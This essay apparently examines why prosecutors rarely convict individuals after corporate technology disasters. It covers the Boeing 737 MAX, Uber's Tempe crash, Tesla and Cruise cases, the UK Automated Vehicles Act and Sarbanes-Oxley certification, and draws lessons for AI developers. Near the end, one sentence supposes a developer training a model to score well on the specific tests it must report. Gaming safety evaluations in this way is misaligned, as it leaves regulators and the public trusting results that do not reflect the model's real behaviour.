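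In June 2015, Boeing staff told the FAA's training group that MCAS could activate only during a high-speed turn. Boeing later expanded MCAS to operate across nearly the whole speed range, including the low speeds used for takeoff and landing. It told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the change but not the training group, which approved Level B training and left MCAS out of its report. The manuals for American airlines then omitted MCAS too. Boeing accepted this account as true in the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021).

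On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In each case a single faulty sensor activated MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

### The 2021 agreement

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States and, on the same day, filed a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends the charge while the company pays, reforms and cooperates. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training group, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion. Of this, $243.6 million was a fine, which prosecutors set to match what Boeing had saved on simulator training. Another $1.77 billion was for airlines, minus anything Boeing had already paid them, and $500 million was for the victims' families.

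Prosecutors wrote that the misconduct was neither pervasive nor "facilitated by senior management", and gave this as one reason for not appointing an independent monitor.

The families had no say in the agreement. In February 2020 the department had told a representative of the Ethiopian Airlines families that it was not investigating Boeing, and it later apologised for a "miscommunication". Paul Cassell, a law professor who represents many of the families, wanted prosecutors to charge the company's senior leaders. He told NPR (2022) that the government was treating FAA officials as the only victims. In October 2022 the judge partly agreed with him, ruling that Boeing's crime had directly harmed the families and that they had legal rights as crime victims.

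### The trial of Mark Forkner

Mark Forkner led the Boeing team responsible for keeping the FAA's training group informed. In October 2021, a grand jury indicted him on two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts and four counts of wire fraud. Each aircraft parts count carried up to 10 years in prison and each wire fraud count up to 20, according to the Justice Department's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*.

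The judge dismissed both aircraft-parts counts before trial. He held that MCAS, as software, was intangible and therefore not a "part" under the statute, as O'Connor reported in *Two Charges Against Former Boeing 737 Max Chief Technical Pilot Dismissed*. Prosecutors could face the same problem with an AI system if they rely on a law written for physical products.

At trial, the prosecution relied heavily on messages Forkner sent his deputy in November 2016 after a simulator session. He wrote that MCAS was "running rampant" at low speed and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". A week later he proposed that the FAA delete a reference to MCAS from its draft report, saying it operated outside normal flight. Stacey Klein, who dealt with him at the FAA, told the jury that he had lied.

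Forkner's defence was that he learned of the change only after the Lion Air crash. AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution* recounts that a Boeing test pilot blamed a simulator fault and testified that MCAS could not have activated in those conditions. David Loffing, a senior Boeing engineer, testified that Forkner later phoned him and he confirmed the change. But nobody could produce an email, text or memo about the call, and the engineering document that Forkner's team kept receiving still described the old version of MCAS.

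The jury took less than two hours to acquit the former Boeing technical pilot. One juror saw the case as a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", according to Godlewski's *Former Boeing Tech Pilot Found Not Guilty in 737 Max Case*.

The simulator fault does not fully explain the messages, because Forkner seems to have believed when he wrote them that MCAS now worked at low speed. But fraud requires an intent to deceive. If he thought the simulator was wrong and kept receiving documents that described the old system, he could have concluded that MCAS had not changed.

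Boeing had already admitted that Forkner knew, but its admission did not bind him or the jury. A company can have good commercial reasons to accept an account of events that a jury would reject. In Britain, a subsidiary of the supermarket chain Tesco accepted responsibility for false accounting in a 2017 deferred prosecution agreement, but prosecutors then failed to convict any of the three executives they had charged.

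### The failed plea deal and the dismissal

In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper programme to prevent fraud, and it asked the families what it should do next. Cassell (2024) replied that the crime had caused losses of at least $12.39 billion and that the law allowed a fine of twice that, or $24.78 billion, about 100 times the original fine. Cassell also asked prosecutors to charge Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, according to AVweb's *Victims’ Attorney Asks DOJ To Fine Boeing; Prosecute Executives* (2024).

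Instead, Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty to the original charge. The judge rejected the deal that December, partly because it let Boeing veto the government's choice of monitor. He also objected to a provision about diversity in choosing the monitor.

In May 2025, under a new administration, the Justice Department signed a non-prosecution agreement and asked the judge to dismiss the charge against Boeing. Boeing agreed to a package worth $1.1 billion, which included a fine, more money for the victims' families and spending on compliance. It could also choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting a monitor.

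Prosecutors argued that the agreement guaranteed a penalty, while a jury might acquit Boeing and leave it with no further punishment. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the judge called the claimed risk of acquittal "unserious", since Boeing's chief executive had signed a confession to every element of the charge. He also thought Forkner's acquittal was a poor guide to how a trial of Boeing would end, because Forkner had presented himself as a scapegoat for the company's culture. The judge still dismissed the case in November 2025, because precedent did not allow him to overrule prosecutors who had acted in good faith.

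The families disagreed about the settlement. Government lawyers said the families of 110 victims either supported a settlement or did not oppose this one (Fortune, 2025). Other families appealed. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Fifth Circuit held that Boeing's breach had ended the 2021 agreement, so there was nothing left to challenge, and that the court had no power to review the dismissal itself. Cassell pointed out in The Volokh Conspiracy that the same court had turned the families away in 2023 for coming too early (*A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*, 2026). The court refused to rehear the case in May 2026 (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

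### Why prosecutors charged no senior executive

To convict someone of this fraud, prosecutors needed to prove that one person knew MCAS had changed, knew the training group had not heard about it, and meant to keep it that way. Loffing knew about the change, but briefing the training group was the job of Forkner's team, and the jury was not sure that Forkner knew. Senior managers wanted Level B training, but prosecutors did not allege that they knew anyone had misled the FAA to get it. Some American courts let jurors combine different employees' knowledge when deciding whether a company is guilty, but no such rule applies to individuals.

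Knowledge was similarly divided within the FAA. Boeing had told the agency's airworthiness staff about the change, and the FAA had approved the aircraft. Forkner's lawyers, Gerger Hennessy Martin (2022), argued that the FAA therefore knew about the change and that it was immaterial. That argument is weak against the charge that Forkner misled the training group, which did not know, but it would be a better defense for an executive charged with manslaughter, who could say that the government's own experts had examined the revised system and considered it safe.

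Because prosecutors charged fraud on the regulator, the case also focused on the people who dealt with the training group. The jury in Forkner's trial never considered why Boeing had let a single sensor activate MCAS. The Fifth Circuit attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS, which fits a case about training. AviationPros, however, reports that the main cause was poor design. A case about the design would have focused on different people, but prosecutors would have needed to charge homicide or a safety offence.

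Officials told the families in 2024 that they could not prove federal manslaughter, Reuters reported. Federal manslaughter law generally covers only places under special federal jurisdiction, such as military bases and American ships, but these deaths were in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Causation would also have been difficult to prove, because the FAA's report set the training for pilots at American airlines, and prosecutors would have had to show that an honest report would have changed what foreign pilots learned. There was some evidence for this. Forkner had written that he pressed Lion Air to drop a request for simulator training, and he called its officials "idiots" for asking.

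The settlement also made executives harder to prosecute. It did not protect Boeing's employees, as Forkner's indictment showed, but the defence lawyer for any senior manager would have quoted its finding about senior management. It also used up the time available to charge individuals. Prosecutors dated the end of the conspiracy to December 2018, so the usual five-year limit would have expired around December 2023, while the three-year agreement was still running. Boeing had waived the limit only for itself. When the department found the breach in May 2024, officials told the families that it was probably too late to charge executives, according to Reuters' *Boeing executives unlikely to be charged over 737 MAX crashes, source says* (2024).

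Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2024) argued that the Justice Department had failed to change Boeing's culture because it refused to prosecute individuals. Their criticism is fairer for 2021, when prosecutors still had nearly three years to bring charges, than for 2024.

### Other disasters

| Disaster | Deaths | People charged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | 346 | One technical pilot | Acquitted |
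| GM ignition switches | 124 | None | GM paid $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement |
| Takata airbags | At least 28 in the United States | Three executives, for fraud | No American trial; Takata pleaded guilty |
| Deepwater Horizon oil rig | 11 | Five, including two supervisors for manslaughter | Nobody went to prison; BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter |
| Fukushima nuclear plant | 44, according to the indictment | Three former executives | Acquitted in 2019 |
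| Grenfell Tower fire | 72 | Police were investigating 58 people in 2024 | Police then expected charging decisions to take until the end of 2026 |

Divided knowledge was also a serious problem at General Motors (GM). A faulty ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which stalled the engine and disabled the airbags. Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, found in 2014 that engineers had treated the stalling as an inconvenience because they did not realise the switch could also disable the airbags. Prosecutors also complained that no federal offence clearly covered selling a dangerously defective car.

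In the Deepwater Horizon case, as at Boeing, prosecutors brought the most serious charges against people well below the top. They charged two supervisors who had accepted the results of a pressure test shortly before the explosion with manslaughter, but eventually dropped those charges. One supervisor pleaded guilty to a pollution misdemeanour, and a jury acquitted the other.

At Fukushima the warning did reach senior management. In 2008 an executive of the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric, learned of an estimate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres there, far above the level the plant could withstand. Prosecutors declined to bring charges, but a panel of citizens forced a trial. The judges acquitted all three defendants because they thought the estimate too uncertain to have obliged them to shut the plant down. An AI executive could make the same argument about a forecast that a future model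 might help someone build a weapon, but it would be harder to make about a test in which the current model had done so.

The Grenfell fire involved many companies as well as many people. At the public inquiry, the cladding makers, contractors and architects blamed one another, which the inquiry's lead lawyer called a "merry-go-round of buck-passing".

### How often prosecutors charge individuals

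These disasters are well known partly because so few people went to prison, so they do not show how often prosecutors charge individuals. *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), by the law professor Brandon Garrett, covers 306 deferred and non-prosecution agreements between American prosecutors and companies from 2001 to 2014. Prosecutors charged officers or employees in connection with 104 of them, or 34 per cent. They charged 414 people in all, an average of about four for each of those companies.

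The 34 per cent figure probably overstates the risk to senior executives. Most of the people charged were not top officers, and Boeing would count among the 34 per cent because prosecutors charged Forkner. Many of the agreements also concerned bribery or financial fraud, where investigators can often trace payments to particular people. Garrett's figures are therefore weak evidence of how often prosecutors charge someone over an unsafe product.

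### Which obstacles an AI developer would share

Knowledge is divided at a large AI developer too, and the staff who describe a model to customers and governments may not be the ones who tested it. The product can also change after the tests, as MCAS changed after Boeing's briefing. Suppose the testers examine a model without internet access, and the policy staff tell a government agency that it has none. If the product team later connects the model to the internet and tells only the security team, the policy staff's statement is no longer true, though nobody lied.

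Written safety policies could remove part of this obstacle. Several leading developers have published policies that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they require before a release. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, for example, a report on the model's abilities and safeguards went to the chief executive and a designated safety officer, who had to decide whether to proceed. Such a report would give prosecutors written proof of what the chief executive was told, which they lacked for Forkner's phone call.

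But a policy like this works only if the report is up to date. Suppose the pump firm's agent could change a dose by no more than 10 per cent, and engineers removed that limit after the safety review. They told the regulator's device experts but not the employee who wrote the training for nurses, so the nurses did not know to watch for large changes. That employee would have Forkner's defence, and the chief executive could say that nobody had mentioned the change. If the firm's policy required the chief executive to sign a list of every change since the review, he or she would either have known about this change or have approved the release without the required list. Approving it without the list would be useful evidence of negligence, though it would not prove that the chief executive knew of the danger.

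A policy can also expose the wrong person to prosecution. Forkner was an obvious target because informing the training group was his job. A designated safety officer could be just as obvious a target, even if the chief executive made the final decision. The policy would need to require a record of what the officer recommended and who approved the release.

No agency certifies general-purpose AI models the way the FAA certifies aircraft, so executives at most AI developers could not defend themselves by pointing to a regulator's approval. Fraud on a regulator would also be harder to charge, because a developer that does not have to describe its model to a regulator has less occasion to deceive one. A published policy could give prosecutors another basis for a fraud charge. If a company promised paying customers that it would run a particular test before release and secretly skipped it, prosecutors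 could argue that it had defrauded those customers. Their case would be much weaker if the promise was vague or the company had openly amended the policy first.

A settlement with the company can use up the time for charging individuals, and no safety policy would prevent that. Prosecutors could ask executives to waive the time limit, as Boeing did, but an executive with a good lawyer would usually refuse. Deciding whom to charge before settling with the company would be safer, although a company that has not yet settled has less reason to hand over evidence against its leaders. Boeing was slow to cooperate even with a settlement in prospect. Prosecutors wrote that its response had "frustrated" their investigation for the first six months.

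## The Uber crash in Tempe: the operator charged, the developers not

At 9.58pm on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving software, and Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and take over in an emergency. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. As in the Boeing case, no senior manager was charged, but unlike Boeing, Uber was not charged either.

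### What the software did

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The timings below come from its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

| Seconds before impact | The software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
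| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that the object will stay still or travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
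| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle directly ahead; holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Takes the steering wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it treated her as a new object and could not detect that she was walking steadily into the car's path.

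Uber had also restricted how the software could brake. If avoiding a crash required very hard braking, the software did nothing for one second, in case it was a false alarm or the operator took over. It gave the operator no warning during that second. It then braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, even though hard braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

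The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever the self-driving software was on. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, whereas the real car was travelling at 39 mph. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre got broadly similar results on a test track. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on, so it could solve the technical problem.

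### What Vasquez and Uber did

Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. On an earlier lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. Her personal phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data contradicted her. Her lawyers instead said that she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat (Billeaud, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*).

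An attentive driver could probably have stopped in time. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds and about 243 feet before it hit Herzberg. Vasquez's lawyers subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop and concluded that she had only 1.8 seconds to react. The NTSB gave a similar figure. Both seem too low, because a car covers less ground while braking than it would at full speed. At almost 45 mph, the car needed about 73 feet to stop, which would have left Vasquez about 2.6 seconds to see Herzberg and start braking.

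Uber had made its tests more dependent on one person's attention. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to a single operator, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, and Uber dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

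Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department. Its head of operations also had to act as safety manager, with no experience in that role. Five days before the crash, another manager, Robbie Miller, emailed the division's head, other executives and lawyers. He warned that some backup drivers did not seem properly vetted or trained, and that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day" in February, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018).

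The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. Herzberg had taken methamphetamine, which may have affected her judgment. The NTSB does not decide who is legally to blame, so its ranking of causes is a poor guide to who deserved a criminal charge.

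### The charging decisions

The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county. Polk (2019) replied in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The letter gives no reasons, and her office offered no further explanation (Jones Day, 2019). Polk also returned the case to the local prosecutors and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen.

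The letter cleared the company and did not mention its managers or engineers. Polk wrote it eight months before the NTSB finished its report. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, called the letter "not necessarily exculpatory", as quoted in Stanford CIS's *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car*.

A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide on 27 August 2020, and she pleaded not guilty the next month, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Operator of self-driving Uber that struck, killed Tempe woman pleads not guilty*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, which means recklessly exposing someone to a risk of death or injury. Her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, but the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The court could reclassify the offence from a felony to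 a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

The lesser charge required a more blameworthy state of mind than negligent homicide, which does not require awareness of the risk. But the plea meant prosecutors did not have to prove that Vasquez caused the death, which her lawyers would have contested at trial.

### Whether prosecutors should have charged the driver

The case against Vasquez was straightforward. She had completed a three-week training course covering jaywalking pedestrians and the limits of the software, and had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber banned phones and told operators to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake. The commentary *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether a backup driver can reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but an attentive driver would have had more than an instant to respond.

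Vasquez's lawyers argued that Uber's design choices had created the risk. In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* (Kratter and Morrison), they asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury, saying that prosecutors had not told jurors about the disabled braking, the software's inability to recognize jaywalkers or the removal of the second operator. They claimed that Vasquez did not know about the first two. They also argued that the jurors should have compared her with a reasonable person monitoring an automated car, not with an ordinary driver.

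Negligent homicide requires a gross departure from reasonable behaviour. People are bad at monitoring machines that rarely fail, and they get worse as the machines become more reliable. Researchers call this automation complacency. If almost anyone in Vasquez's seat would have lost concentration, her doing so was hardly a gross departure. But using a phone is different from letting one's mind wander. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of complacency, yet it also called the 26.5-second glance a clear example of deliberate distraction.

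Uber's failures are therefore a better reason to charge someone at Uber alongside Vasquez than to clear her. Uber could not easily have claimed that an operator's phone use was unforeseeable, because it had already caught 18 operators using their phones.

A prosecutor would still have had to choose a defendant. The obvious candidate was whoever decided to put one operator in each car, but that person might not have known how the software restricted braking. The engineers who restricted it could have said they expected an attentive operator, and that sudden braking for imaginary obstacles is also dangerous. A similar division of knowledge protected Boeing's executives. Miller's email would have helped prove awareness, as the instructors' letter did against Peter Kite, but it reached the executives only five days before the crash. They could have replied that five days was too little time to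 retrain hundreds of operators, although they could have suspended the tests in an afternoon.

Uber's managers could also have shown a jury a good safety record. The company's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Between September 2016 and the crash, they had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit Uber's. Miller's figures appear much worse, but they may include minor damage and cars under human control.

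There was also no obvious regulatory offence. Uber broke no federal standard by disabling emergency braking, because none required it, and Arizona did not require companies to submit a safety plan before testing. A prosecutor would have had to charge a general crime such as manslaughter or endangerment. In Massachusetts, where courts convicted the owner of the Cocoanut Grove nightclub over its locked exits, a prosecutor could have focused on Uber's disabled braking system.

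### Gardena and Cruise

In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light and hit a car, killing the two people in it. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to supervise it, and at that time it did not stop for traffic lights. Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with vehicular manslaughter, but did not charge Tesla or anyone who worked there. Billeaud described this as apparently the first US felony case against someone using a partly automated driving system. Aziz Riad pleaded no contest in 2023 and received two years' probation.

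The case against Aziz Riad was in one way stronger than the case against Vasquez, because Autopilot was working as Tesla had designed it and a driver who looked up would have seen the red light. But Aziz Riad was a customer, whom Tesla had trained far less than Uber trained Vasquez, and the name Autopilot arguably encouraged drivers to trust the product too much.

Civil courts can divide responsibility in such cases. In August 2025 a Florida jury found a Tesla driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash with Autopilot engaged, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. A criminal jury cannot divide guilt into shares. It can convict both the driver and a manager, but only if prosecutors charge both.

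Courts outside the United States have also held the person in the car responsible. In February 2026 China's Supreme People's Court published one such case as guidance for other judges. A drunk man had switched on his car's driver assistance and gone to sleep in the passenger seat. He had fitted a device to fool the system that checks whether the driver is paying attention. The trial court convicted him of dangerous driving.

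The Cruise case involved a car with nobody in the driver's seat. In October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise's written report to the federal safety regulator left out the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation, and it paid a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement.

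Prosecutors did not charge any Cruise employee, although the chief executive resigned and the company dismissed several other leaders. Intent would have been hard to prove. Lawyers hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to show officials the full video, but that a poor internet connection had sometimes interrupted it. An employee could say they thought the regulator had already seen the dragging, though that would not explain why the written report omitted it. Under the usual five-year limit, federal prosecutors could still charge an individual until about October 2028.

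### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that human operators of automated systems can absorb the blame for failures they had only limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who built it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early news reports blamed human error. But no instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, so the operators had to infer it from a reading that turned out to be misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

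The second example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. Many reports focused on the pilots' confusion and mentioned only later that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

Elish accepts that operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

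Vasquez fits this idea only partly. She had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, with a clear view, working brakes and enough time, so she deserved some of the blame. But Elish is right that punishing her helped protect the system's designers. Tempe's police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault, before anyone outside the company could have understood how the software worked.

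Aziz Riad's case fits Elish's theory less well, since his car's software did not fail in any unexpected way. The Cruise case is a harder test because there was no operator to take the blame. Blame then fell on the company, as the theory would suggest, but prosecutors did not charge an individual. Removing the operator from a system may leave nobody personally at risk of prosecution.

The nurse in the infusion-pump example could easily become a moral crumple zone. If the agent makes 3 dangerous errors in 10,000 doses and a nurse checks 50 doses a shift, the nurse will encounter one about every 67 shifts. Most people would struggle to stay alert for errors that rare. A nurse who ignored an alarm to watch television would be in much the same position as Vasquez, but one whose screen did not show the dose clearly, or whom the firm had told to supervise 40 pumps at once, would be more like the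 operators at Three Mile Island.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Britain has tried to settle in advance who is responsible. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a human monitoring it. The car must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives.

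The immunity has limits. A user-in-charge must still take over when the car gives a proper warning, and becomes responsible again if they do not do so in the time allowed. They also remain responsible for things the software does not control, such as insurance and seat belts.

Each authorised car must have a company, called an authorised self-driving entity, that is responsible for ensuring the car continues to meet the standard. If the car drives badly, the regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or withdraw the authorisation. These are civil penalties, and nobody goes to prison for a driving error by the software.

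The criminal offences concern safety information. A company commits a crime if it gives the authorities false or misleading information, or withholds information it has to provide. It has a defence if it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. A more serious offence applies if someone dies or is seriously injured in an incident to which the false or missing information was relevant.

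Within the company, the people most exposed to prosecution are the "nominated individual", whom the company must name as responsible for the information it supplies, and senior managers who consented to the offence or connived in it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for the basic offence and 14 years for the more serious one. An engineer who holds neither position is much less exposed, unless he or she deliberately helps to commit the offence.

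The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it depends on further regulations. The government plans to have the whole system in force in the second half of 2027, and it moved permits for small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses forward to spring 2026.

The Act would not have protected Vasquez, because its immunity covers only cars that the government has authorised to drive themselves, and she was supervising a prototype that needed a human to watch it. The Act would have been more relevant to the Cruise case, where the false report would probably have been an offence by the company and its nominated individual. But the woman was injured before Cruise filed the report, so the maximum sentence would probably have been two years.

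A similar law for medical AI would protect the nurse from prosecution for the dosing agent's mistakes, at least until an alarm sounded. If the pump firm hid the 3 test errors from the regulator and a patient died of the same kind of error, the firm's nominated individual could face up to 14 years in prison. Like other laws against deception, the law would not apply to a chief executive who disclosed the errors and obtained authorisation before the release.

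## Sarbanes-Oxley and the British senior manager rules: signing under threat of prison

Britain's law on self-driving cars requires a company to name someone responsible for its safety information. The United States has had a comparable rule for company accounts since 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The chief executive and finance chief of every company that files reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must personally certify its accounts.

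Executives who sign a certificate vouching for their company's accounts find it harder to plead ignorance, because they had every reason to check them. Signing a false certificate is also a crime in itself, even if no investor lost money.

### What the executives sign

Two sections of the Act require certificates. Under section 302, each officer certifies that they have reviewed the report, that as far as they know it contains no false or misleading statement about anything important, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. They must also tell the auditors about serious weaknesses in those controls and any fraud by managers. Section 302 carries no criminal penalty of its own, and the SEC enforces it through civil cases.

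The threat of prison comes from section 906, which requires the officers to certify that the report "fully complies" with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances (vLex, *18 U.S.C. § 1350*). An officer who signs knowing that the report falls short faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. One who does so "willfully" faces up to 20 years and $5 million (FindLaw, *18 U.S.C. § 1350*).

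The two levels are hard to tell apart because even the lower one requires knowledge. Courts often take "willfully" to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, but few finance chiefs who knowingly sign false accounts could think it legal. Neither level covers carelessness, so an officer who signs without reading the report is not guilty under section 906 unless prosecutors can show wilful blindness.

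### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

Richard Scrushy founded and ran HealthSouth, an Alabama-based chain of rehabilitation clinics that overstated its earnings by $2.7 billion. He was the first chief executive charged under Sarbanes-Oxley, and many people thought the case against him was among the strongest of its time, according to CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted*. Fifteen former HealthSouth executives had pleaded guilty. Alabama Public Radio's *Scrushy found not guilty* (2005) reported that the defence blamed the fraud on Scrushy's aides, including all five finance chiefs who had worked for him.

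Scrushy did not testify. In June 2005, after 21 days of deliberation, the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts. According to SC Media's *Scrushy experiences joy of SOX and walks free*, he was acquitted because he convinced jurors that he did not know about the false figures.

The prosecutor, Alice Martin, told CNNMoney (2005) that she did not think the acquittal "says anything" about Sarbanes-Oxley. The law professor John Coffee noted in the Los Angeles Times (2005) that false certification was only one of the 36 counts. Both points are fair, since the jury rejected the ordinary fraud charges too. But the certificate was supposed to help prosecute chief executives who, like Scrushy, blame their subordinates. It proved that he had vouched for the accounts, but prosecutors still had to prove from other evidence that he knew they were false.

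Prosecutors had more success with the offence against people who worked more closely with the accounts. Two of the finance chiefs, Weston Smith and William Owens, pleaded guilty to false certification among other crimes. In 2009 Scrushy lost a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower. An Alabama judge found that he had taken part in the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

Prosecutors have seldom relied on section 906 since. They usually charge executives with securities fraud or wire fraud, which carry sentences at least as long and do not depend on who signed the accounts. A safety certificate for AI could add more than section 906 did, because no general law makes it a crime to mislead the public about the safety of a free chatbot.

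### Whether accounts became more reliable

The accounting researchers Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) compared American companies before and after the Act. They found that companies increasingly used accounting estimates to make their profits look better until 2002, and did so less afterwards. But companies then more often changed how they ran the business to raise reported profits, for example by cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Those tactics are usually legal, and the accounts that report them can be accurate.

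The study cannot isolate the effect of the signature, because the same Act created a new regulator for auditors and tightened the rules on internal controls. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem (2007) looked at certification more directly. In the summer of 2002 the SEC had ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. Share prices hardly reacted to whether they did. Investors may already have known which companies to distrust, so this is only weak evidence that certificates are useless.

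An AI developer could respond to a certificate as those companies responded to Sarbanes-Oxley. It might stop misreporting test results and instead train the model to do well on the particular tests it has to report.

### Britain's senior managers

British banks have had a different system since March 2016, which assigns responsibility in advance. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities that lists the parts of the business they answer for. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can impose civil fines or bans on a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulator has to prove that the manager did not take those steps. The government had planned to make managers prove that they did, but it dropped the idea before the system started, as Financial Reporter's *'Reckless' senior bankers face jail under new law* noted.

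The case closest to an AI release concerned Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of the bank TSB. In 2018, TSB's move of its customers to a new computer system went badly wrong and disrupted its services. Abarca had assured the board that the supplier was ready to run the system. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority found that he had not first obtained enough assurance from the supplier or properly considered whether to investigate further. Its *Final Notice* (2023) set a fine of £116,600, reduced to £81,620 because he settled.

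Abarca gave an assurance without checking it well enough, conduct that section 906 does not cover. Nobody had to prove that he lied. A head of safety who relied on the supplier's word when telling a chief executive that a bought-in AI model was ready would be in much the same position.

Such cases are rare. *Rumblings over UK review of 'bad apples' regime* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened 53 investigations in the system's first six years, but the regulators took action against only one person, Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, for mishandling a whistleblower's complaint. The pace may have picked up. Ashurst found that the FCA opened cases against 45 individuals between November 2024 and July 2025, and that 7 of them were senior managers, including three chief executives.

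Staley's second case is more relevant to certificates. The FCA banned him from senior roles in finance for approving a letter from Barclays that misled the regulator about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. Staley knew the truth about the relationship himself, so he could not blame a subordinate for the error.

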